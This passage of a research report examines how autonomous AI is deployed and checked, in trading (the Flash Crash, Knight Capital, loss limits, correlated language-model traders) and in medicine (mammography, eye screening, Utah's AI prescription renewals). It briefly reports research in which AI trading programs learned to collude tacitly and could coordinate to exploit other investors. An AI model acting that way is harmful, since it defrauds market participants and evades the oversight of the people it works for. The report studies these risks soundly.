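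Even a perfect record of past prices can't show how the market would have reacted to a new strategy. An order to buy a hundred shares may not move the price, but an order for a million pushes it up and alerts other firms' programs. Once a strategy makes money, competitors copy it, and the market no longer behaves as it did in the test data.

Programs that are safe on their own may also be dangerous together. Suppose 50 firms each have a program that sells when the price drops by 3%, and each firm's selling lowers the price by another 0.1%. A firm that tests its own program will see a 3% fall become 3.1%, which looks harmless. If all 50 programs sell at once, the fall becomes 8%. No firm could discover this without knowing what the others' programs do.

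### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Markets were already nervous that day about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's recent trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished, according to the joint report on the crash by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted by TraderPlanet.

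According to the official report, as quoted in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), the company had taken price and time into account in an earlier sale, and took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the whole sale took 20 minutes, at least 15 times as fast.

High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then began selling them, often to each other. That increased volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. The fund's program sold in proportion to volume, so it sold faster just as real buyers were running out.

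Other firms bought the falling futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. At 2:45:28 the futures exchange's computer paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. The price steadied and started to recover, but many firms had already switched off their trading programs, and some shares had almost no buyers left. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities went through at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points before recovering to close 348 points down, according to *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

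Exchanges later canceled the trades that were more than 60% away from the earlier price, so an investor who had sold at half that price had to accept the loss.

The fund's program had no price limit, and exchanges had no common rule to pause trading in a single stock. Either safeguard might have made the crash much milder, though the cause is still disputed. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by one of the futures regulator's commissioners, concluded that there was no single culprit. American prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing huge orders that day without intending to fill them, and he pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and market manipulation.

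### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function in the router that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function used a counter to determine when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, and nobody tested whether the old function still worked.

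In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the router and reused the switch that had once turned on the old function. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no rule requiring it.

On the morning of August 1, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old function by name, beginning at about 8:01. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders that reached the eighth server turned on the old function. The function couldn't detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the old function as well.

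In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of other shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million. It also moved the prices that other people paid. In 37 stocks, the price changed by more than 10% while Knight's orders made up more than half of the trading.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no program enforced it. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, a pace that would exceed the limit in less than a second. Knight relied on staff to watch a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have exposed the fault at once, but Knight had no such check.

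Weak liability can't explain why Knight took this risk, because Knight itself bore most of the damage and a second technician's check would have cost perhaps an hour's pay. The adoption condition assumes that a firm knows roughly how much harm to expect, but Knight apparently didn't know the danger existed. Making firms pay for a larger share of the harm may do little about dangers they have overlooked.

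### Limits, kill switches and trading halts

The SEC had adopted its Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Most of it had been in force for over a year by the time of Knight's loss. Knight checked orders for mistakes mainly before they reached the router, but the fault was in the router. Brokers largely vouch for their own compliance, as driverless truck companies do in Texas. The rule requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply, and the SEC found after the loss that Knight's 2012 certification was defective.

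Since 2018, the European Union's standard for algorithmic trading, RTS 6, has required firms to test a new program away from the real market, then introduce it with preset limits on what it can trade and how much. Firms must also have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once, and monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. Their systems must be able to cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

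RTS 6 also requires tests to show that a program won't contribute to disorderly trading. That is much harder to establish, because it depends on other firms' programs, and a firm testing privately can only guess how those will behave.

Trading halts apply to every trader, whoever caused the problem. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC was working with exchanges on pauses for individual stocks. In the current American system, a stock can't trade outside a band around its recent average price, and if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. Halts can also cause trouble, as on 24 August 2015, when nearly 1,300 of them made it harder to price the funds that held the halted stocks.

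### Limiting losses instead of proving safety

These controls don't establish that a trading program is safe. They limit what it can lose. If a program fails *f* times a year and no failure can cost more than *C*, the yearly loss is at most

*f* × *C*

Verifying safety means trying to show that *f* is very small. A firm can instead contain failures by making *C* small, and then it can tolerate not knowing *f* very well. It can also stop the program after each failure until a person has found the cause, which keeps *f* down.

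Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. If a program had blocked new orders once those positions reached $50 million, a loss at the same rate would have been about $3.5 million. A person would have been too slow to do this, because at Knight's average pace, a two-minute delay would have added almost $300 million in unwanted positions.

Containment lets a firm verify the limits on a trading strategy without fully understanding the strategy. It's very hard to predict what a strategy will do in every market, but a program that blocks orders above a limit is simple, and engineers can test it by sending it orders that are too large. By this standard, a firm could reach readiness in trading at a reasonable cost, as long as the harm it worries about is its own loss.

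Harm is easier to contain when the risk is financial than when lives are at stake. A firm can divide a financial risk into pieces as small as it likes and keep enough capital to pay for several failures. An exchange can cancel a trade, and a court can order compensation. A fatal crash can't be divided into smaller losses, and no payment can reverse a death. Truck operators can contain harm by lowering speeds or keeping people away, as mines do, but doing so on a public highway would make the truck much less useful. Stopping is also more dangerous for a truck, which may block a lane, than for a trading program, which leaves its owner holding shares that may lose value.

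Containment is weakest against failures that involve many firms. The fund whose sale set off the Flash Crash was making a legitimate trade, and a limit on its capital wouldn't have stopped it. In the example of the 50 programs, each firm could stay within its limits while the price fell by 8%. Halts can interrupt such a fall on a regulated exchange, but cryptocurrencies trade on many venues worldwide with no common halt. A large enough loss can also spread to banks and pension funds, and the people who depend on them can't undo it by canceling trades.

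### Trading by language models

Trading agents built on language models could save firms a lot in wages by doing the work of highly paid analysts and portfolio managers, such as reading company reports, weighing news and choosing investments. If firms deploy autonomous AI first where it saves the most on labor, this work should be among the first to lose its human supervisors.

So far there is little sign that financial firms are giving AI agents broad autonomy in trading. In October 2026 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of British financial firms, which Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarizes. Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had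 agents with broad autonomy. The survey covers all kinds of financial work, so even those 2% may not use such agents for trading. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in functions vital to the financial system was still limited.

The previous survey, in 2024, also put full autonomy at 2%, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*. But it counted all uses of AI, while the new one counts firms that use agents, so the matching figures don't show that autonomy has stayed the same. The figures also depend on how a survey defines autonomy. A June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms had given them autonomy. Many of these agents would probably count as restricted or conditional in the British survey.

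Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that agents at the bank DBS draft credit assessments, and agents at the payments company Stripe write more than 1,300 software changes a week, which people review. The most autonomous system they describe approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, but only within preset rules. Hsu and colleagues argue that adoption is slower than the technology would allow because finance has no shared way to test agents or describe what they may do. In April 2026, American bank regulators issued guidance that left generative and agentic AI out of the rules for managing model risk.

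If Hsu and colleagues are right that a lack of safety evidence is holding back autonomous AI in well-paid work, that counts against the first part of the claim. But they are proposing their own testing scheme, so they have a reason to emphasize the gap. Human traders, who have an interest in keeping their jobs, told St. Clair (2026) in November 2026, in *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*, that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while. Agents may be adopted faster in payments than in trading, since finance already has more tools that let agents act than its high stakes would suggest.

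### Do the agents act alike?

Almost everything known about how such agents trade with each other comes from simulations. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) replaced the rule-following traders in a simulated market with language models of varying ability. Traders sometimes act in ways that don't move a wrong price back toward the true value. These mistakes tend to cancel out when traders make them independently, but the best language models made them together, and the correlation was stronger among more capable models.

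The arithmetic shows why this matters. If *n* traders make errors of the same typical size, and any two have a correlation of *ρ*, the typical error of their average is smaller than one trader's error by a factor of

√(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*ρ*)

When 100 traders make independent errors, the error in their average is a tenth of a single trader's. With a correlation of 0.25 between their errors, it is about half, and adding thousands more traders hardly reduces it.

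*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a measurement from a prediction market in which ten language models were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. If every pair of models was equally correlated, the correlation was about 0.68, and a hundred such models would be equivalent to about 1.5 independent forecasters. The paper also describes a market simulation that used decisions made by language models to look for the number of agents at which their similarity causes a crash. None of the academic trading agents rated in the paper included the controls that market rules require. A firm could add those controls before using such an agent, but testing the agent alone wouldn't show whether the controls work.

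In research at the Federal Reserve, however, language models herded less than human subjects and relied mostly on their own information, according to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey also describes an experiment in which models copied analysts' ratings that researchers showed them. The two results may be compatible. Many models in a real market would probably read the same analysis, which could lead them to act alike even if they ignored what other traders did.

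Agents can also disrupt a market without acting alike. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic auction experiments with language models in place of human buyers and sellers. Human markets usually settle near the price that balances supply and demand. The models' markets got there more slowly or not at all, so some worthwhile trades didn't happen. Models from different families behaved quite differently, which might make a market with many kinds of agents less prone to herding.

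Agents might also learn to cooperate against other investors. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by the economists Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein on investors who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling. AI traders with better information could coordinate to exploit these investors, for example by pushing a price up, waiting for them to follow and then selling to them. In earlier simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Yan Ji, programs that learned by trial and error made larger profits than competition should allow, without communicating. Laws against collusion generally require an agreement, which these programs did not make.

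The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements are running simulations, called Project Logos, in which AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, has argued that existing rules weren't designed for autonomous agents and has questioned whether firms can rely on a person to oversee everything agents do, as reported in Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

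Simulated markets leave out much of what happens in real ones, including the limits and halts that might stop a crash and the people who might step in to buy. Supervisors would need records of what agents did in live markets, matched across firms, to find out whether agents at different firms move together. None of the research covered in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* had such records.

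## Which clinical tasks are handed to AI, and how well is safety checked first?

A trading firm can cap the loss from a faulty program, and an exchange can cancel a bad trade, but no one can undo a stroke. Letting AI act alone therefore requires more evidence in medicine than in trading. The amount of evidence varies widely across four medical uses of AI, which also differ in how much work they save. In the United States, many of the rules come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including some software.

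| Use | What the AI does without a clinician | Work it saves | Evidence required before use in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note-taking | Drafts a note that the clinician signs | Typing during and after visits | Usually none |
| Image reading | Usually marks or sorts images for a radiologist | Part of the reading time | FDA clearance, often without a clinical trial |
| Diagnosis without a clinician | Gives the patient a result | A specialist's examination | FDA authorization, which rested on a trial for the first such device |
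| Prescribing and renewing | Sends an order to a pharmacy | A doctor's review or a visit | In Utah, a safety plan agreed with the state |

### Drafting notes and reading mammograms

AI scribes listen to a visit and draft the doctor's note. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, lists them among the benefits clinicians can already get from AI. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Tierney et al., 2025) covers more than 7,000 doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California who used scribes in about 2.5 million visits. The doctors saved nearly 16,000 hours, or less than half a minute per visit.

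Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to a control group. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% relative to the control group, and the other made no clear difference. Scribes have spread quickly even though they save little time per visit. It probably helped that the drafts are easy to check, since the doctor was in the room and can compare them with what the patient said. A doctor who signs a draft without reading it may still pass an allergy the scribe invented on to the next clinic.

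When AI helps read medical images, the time it saves is more expensive. The FDA has authorized well over a thousand AI-enabled devices, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most of the radiology devices mark suspicious areas or move urgent scans up the queue, and a radiologist still decides.

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely replace some of radiologists' work reading mammograms. Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammograms, and two radiologists normally read each one. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading supported by AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, used the score to send it to one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious findings for them.

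Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that reading work fell by 44% and radiologists detected 29% more cancers. Sending every mammogram to one reader instead of two would have halved the work, so about 88% probably went to one reader.

The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. The trial used this measure because detecting more cancers doesn't prove that screening has become safer, as some small tumors would never have caused harm. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial's rule was to accept AI as no worse if the data ruled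 out a 20% increase, and the upper limit of 1.18 narrowly met it.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. This is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It doesn't show that AI could replace both, because a radiologist read every image in the trial.

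Researchers reported the 44% labor saving in 2023, according to ecancer. The main safety result, the count of interval cancers, required following the women for two years and was published in January 2026. Lund University reported then that many Swedish regions had already started to introduce the method. Those regions seem not to have waited for the main safety result, though they had earlier evidence that AI helped to find more cancers.

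### Diagnosing eye disease without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, and early detection and treatment prevent much of the resulting blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, the first device to give a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months.

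*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested the system at ten sites on 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. An independent reading center judged who had the disease, using more detailed photographs than the software received. The targets, fixed in advance, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%.

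Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had disease that needed a referral, and the software flagged 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. Adjusted for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The software met a stated level of performance before anyone used it in routine care, as readiness requires.

This was possible because the task was narrow. The disease was common among the patients, it was visible in their eyes on the day of the test, and a patient the software missed could return a year later. But the software detects only diabetic damage, while a specialist might notice glaucoma or a tumor during the same examination.

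Autonomous retinopathy screening spread slowly despite strong evidence that it works. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found only about 15,000 claims for it in a large database that ran to mid-2023, though more than 30 million Americans have diabetes. One likely reason is that a primary care clinic has to buy the camera and train staff, while most of the work saved would have been done by eye specialists elsewhere. This supports the idea that labor savings for the buyer influence deployment.

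### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has a program that temporarily waives state rules so that companies can test AI. Under this program, residents have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI service called Doctronic since January 2026. The service covers about 190 medicines and charges $4 per renewal, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of the old prescription. The software checks a national pharmacy database, and then the patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the software can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new medicine, change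 a dose or renew a controlled substance.

Doctronic charges $4 for an AI renewal, about a tenth of the $39 it charges for a video visit with a doctor. If a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, $4 pays for 96 seconds. That price would be hard to sustain unless doctors stop reviewing each renewal or Doctronic earns money from the same patients in other ways.

Doctronic's proposal cites the burden on doctors as one reason to start with prescription renewals. AI isn't the only way to reduce that burden. According to an American Medical Association article cited in the proposal, doctors could save two hours a day by authorizing a year of refills at once.

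The evidence that Doctronic submitted before the launch came from urgent care, not prescription renewals. In a study of 500 urgent-care visits by video or phone, the AI's top diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study. An urgent-care visit begins with a new complaint, while renewing a prescription safely depends on noticing what has changed since a doctor chose the medicine.

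### When the doctors stop checking

The agreement introduces autonomy in three phases. At first, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals by itself and doctors review each one afterward. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The original agreement ended the first phase after 250 patients. The state later changed this to require 250 renewals and state approval for each group of medicines, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a clear improvement, because 250 safe renewals of cholesterol drugs provide little information about blood thinners. The state also removed the headache drug butalbital and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list of medicines.

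Doctronic was still in the first phase about seven months after the launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. A doctor approves each renewal in that phase, so the AI assists but isn't yet autonomous. Nonalgorithmic reports, from data that journalists obtained, that patients made 2,317 requests through September and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only those completed renewals count toward the 250 that each group of medicines needs, at most two groups could have qualified for the second phase by then.

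The early results look good at first sight. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of these recommendations. A second doctor looked at the case when the first wanted more information. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor, because a second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first doctors accepted, and had independently rejected 9% of them, both doctors would have agreed with the AI in only 83% of cases.

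By September, 13 renewals had raised safety concerns, and both doctors thought the AI had judged them wrongly. That is 3% of about 430, so these may be the cases missing from the 97%. This does not show that patients were harmed, since doctors were reviewing the renewals before they went out. About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers did find weaknesses that users could deliberately exploit.

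The AI passed the other 28% of cases to doctors, who thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would save doctors more time, but it would probably also let through more bad renewals. If Doctronic makes this change after the first phase, the doctors' earlier reviews will be of a more cautious version than the one patients use.

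Even a first phase with no serious errors would reveal little about rare ones. By the 3/*n* rule that applies to truck crashes, 250 renewals without a serious error are consistent with a rate of up to 1.2%. If the true rate were one in a thousand, doctors who reviewed 1,250 renewals would still have a 29% chance of seeing no serious error. At that rate, a service renewing a million prescriptions a year would make about 1,000 serious errors a year.

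### Who answers for a bad renewal

Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue. The state also requires companies in the program to either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and Doctronic says it has such a policy, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Self-insurance protects patients only if the company has enough money to pay.

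Doctronic's terms of service may weaken these protections. According to Nonalgorithmic, an August 2026 article in JAMA Internal Medicine reported that the terms capped damages and required patients to arbitrate individually. The state says its agreements prohibit companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, and it has listed changes to Doctronic's terms among its improvements to the pilot. If patients with moderate injuries decide a claim isn't worth pursuing, Doctronic will bear less of the harm than its insurance policy suggests.

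Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name. Once the AI sends renewals by itself, that doctor may be responsible for a decision they never saw.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which oversees the state's doctors, learned of the agreement only after the service had started. In April it called for an immediate suspension, arguing that each renewal requires a fresh assessment and that financial motives had overridden the duty to have medical professionals review such proposals first. Doctors' financial interest in keeping this work doesn't make the board's medical argument wrong. The state kept the pilot running and set up a joint working group with the board.

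In October 2026 Utah approved three more health AI pilots, which could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). One lets Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams, from $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

Two doctors must approve each of Nolla's prescriptions at first. To move past this stage, the AI has to agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that rules out treatment, such as pregnancy. A severe adverse event would return the service to full review by doctors. Nolla faces stricter review than Doctronic did at its launch, although a wrong acne cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart drug. The state may have learned from criticism of its earlier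 pilot, or it may be more careful with new prescriptions than with renewals.

### Why agreement with doctors isn't proof

According to Utah's slides, the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI about as often as with each other. This is reassuring about everyday judgment, but when competent doctors disagree, nobody knows who is right, so a test against their opinions can't distinguish the AI's errors from ordinary differences of opinion. In such a test, a mistake that the AI and the doctors share also counts as a success.

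The doctors also judged the renewals from the information that the AI had collected. If a patient's kidneys have weakened without the patient knowing, the AI may approve the renewal and the doctor may agree, because neither has seen a blood test that shows the change. According to the JAMA Internal Medicine article, public documents don't show whether Doctronic can see laboratory results or doctors' notes. Two medicines on its list, levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, require blood tests for safe use.

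Ordinary renewals also have gaps, since a clinician who approves a request in a few seconds may not check the latest tests. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy compared the pilot with what clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription as it considered whether to require access to patients' records. A fair trial would compare AI renewals with ordinary ones and track outcomes in both groups of patients.

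Checking for harm takes time because it can appear late. Too much thyroid hormone can weaken a patient's bones over years, and by the time a bone breaks, neither the patient nor the doctor may connect it with routine prescription renewals. Heart attacks and strokes are common among people who take heart drugs, so a few extra would be hard to notice without a comparison group.

A system that works in one hospital may also fail in another, where patients are older or sicker or staff record symptoms differently. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed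 two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Hospitals had adopted it with little outside evidence that it worked, though it only advised clinicians, who could still find the cases it missed.

### Doctors who defer to the machine

Clinicians who review an AI's output may trust it too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

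Deferring to the AI can remove most of the benefit of a human check. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a doctor working alone would get 80% of those cases right. If the AI's answer didn't influence the doctor, errors would remain in 1% of all cases. If the doctor deferred as much as the least experienced radiologists did, errors would remain in 4%. The experiment may overstate the problem, because radiologists have more at stake in real decisions and can learn where a particular system fails.

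Doctors may also lose skill when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one such growth in 28% of patients before the introduction and 22% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the centers might explain part of the drop.

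MASAI avoided a common mistake by testing radiologists and software together, so its results include the effect of any deference to the software. Utah's first phase is less informative because the reviewing doctors see what the AI recommends, and some of the 91% agreement could be deference.

### Recalls and the FDA

The FDA clears most AI devices because they are similar enough to a device already on the market, and this route often requires no clinical trial. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices the agency had authorized by November 2024. Companies had issued 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

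This is evidence that some devices entered patient care with faults that earlier testing might have caught. It doesn't show that limited validation caused the recalls, since devices without trials may differ in other ways, such as how widely hospitals use them. A recall doesn't prove that anyone was harmed, and the fault may be unrelated to the AI. Devices that were never recalled may also have faults that went unnoticed or unreported. Nearly all of these devices assist clinicians, so the study provides little evidence about autonomous ones.

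How much evidence the FDA demands depends on what the software does and who uses it. The FDA usually doesn't regulate AI scribes as medical devices. It also exempts some software that recommends treatments to clinicians, if they can examine the reasons and decide independently. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy further for some software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. The exemption for such software relies on the clinician's independent judgment, which the mammography experiment suggests can be weak.

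An AI that renews medicines directly for patients can't rely on that exemption, because no clinician has to examine its reasons. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own requirements, and by July 2026 the FDA had signaled it didn't plan to intervene. Utah maintains that its pilots don't affect the FDA's authority, so the agency could still act. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Oskowitz said the company tries to avoid going too deeply into regulation.

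A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe medicines under federal conditions where state law allows it, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. For now, the FDA doesn't scrutinize AI more closely as it becomes more autonomous. IDx-DR had to pass a trial before it could look for one disease, while a state agreement lets Doctronic work toward renewing prescriptions for about 190 medicines on its own.

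### When the alternative is no care

Requiring proof of safety before using AI can lead to deaths where clinicians are scarce, because a patient who can't find a doctor can't choose a careful examination instead. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. The Utah Department of Commerce estimates that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate mental health care, and it cited this estimate to justify a separate pilot in which the company Legion Health renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines.

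Eye screening provides the best evidence for this argument. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during their diabetes visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group had an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw a specialist.

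Suppose these rates and IDx-DR's sensitivity apply to 1,000 patients with retinopathy. With referral alone, 220 would see a specialist. The AI would detect about 870, of whom about 560 would see one. More patients would see a specialist with the AI than with referral alone as long as it detected more than 34% of cases. This estimate combines two trials with different patients, and finding disease doesn't guarantee treatment, but the margin is large. An AI that is clearly worse than a specialist can still help more people if it reaches patients whom specialists don't.

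But this argument also supports spreading a system that has already passed a trial. It is weaker for an unproven system, because a wrong result can be worse than none. A patient wrongly given a clear result may ignore symptoms, and a patient whose medicine has become dangerous is better off without a renewal.

For renewals, the answer depends on who uses the service. Let *u* be the share of users who would otherwise go without their medicine, *B* the average benefit to each of them, and *D* the average harm to each of the others, who lose a better check by a clinician. The service does more good than harm when

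*uB* > (1 − *u*)*D*

If *B* is three times *D*, the service helps overall as long as more than a quarter of its users would have gone without. Doctronic could estimate *u* by asking patients what they would have done without the service. People with the least access to care may also be the least likely to use the service. A pharmacist told Drug Topics (2026) that it might not work for patients who lack internet access or aren't comfortable with technology.

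Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that patients' failure to take their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that difficulty getting prescriptions accounts for about 30% of the problem. That would be 37,500 deaths a year, or about 375 in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's population. If AI renewals prevented a tenth of Utah's deaths, a year's delay would mean about 38 more deaths there.

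These figures are uncertain because they rest on the assumption that deaths divide in the same proportions as the causes of missed medicines. Pavelle's 30% also includes people who can't afford their medicines, for whom a quick renewal may not be enough. The argument from scarcity depends on benefits for which Utah had no robust evidence about three months into the pilot, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

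Regulators can also collect evidence without withholding AI from everyone. During the MASAI trial, half of the women received AI-supported screening. Utah could randomly offer AI renewals to some patients whose prescriptions are about to run out, then compare their missed doses, hospital visits and deaths with those of the other patients. Detecting a difference in deaths would take a large trial, but a much smaller one could show whether more patients kept taking their medicines.

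### From easier tasks to harder ones

In medicine, full autonomy has so far moved mostly from easier tasks to harder ones. It began with detecting one eye disease from a photograph. Prescription renewals are harder because the right answer depends on the patient's history and on tests that the AI may not see. Nolla's service must both diagnose and choose a treatment, but it handles only mild acne and chooses among a few creams.

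A specialist's diagnosis or a radiologist's reading costs far more than a routine prescription renewal, yet people still supervise nearly all of that work. Labor savings per case therefore don't explain why renewals were handed to AI first. Renewals are numerous, however, so the total savings could be large, and doctors would be glad to give up the task. Utah's AI office says it started with refills because they are a narrow task with a clear safety question, and Doctronic gave the burden on doctors as one reason for the same choice. Both explanations are plausible. Together with the slow spread of proven eye screening, they suggest that savings matter most among tasks that already look manageable.

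A task that looks easy isn't necessarily ready for autonomy. Regulators have required less evidence in advance as the tasks have become harder. IDx-DR met fixed targets in a trial of its actual task, while Utah is gathering most of its evidence about renewals from patients who already use the service. For now, doctors review the renewals to protect those patients, and the state can refuse to end that review.

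Blood thinners will be a good test of how the state uses that power. Doctronic's list includes apixaban, which prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding at the wrong dose. The rules require 250 renewals in each group of medicines, however serious the harm from an error could be. If 250 renewals of blood thinners produce no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as one in 83.

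## What can stop savings from setting the order of deployment?

The state of Utah decides when doctors can stop reviewing an AI's prescription renewals. European regulators have faced a similar decision about whether airliners can fly without a second pilot at the controls, and so far they have not allowed it.

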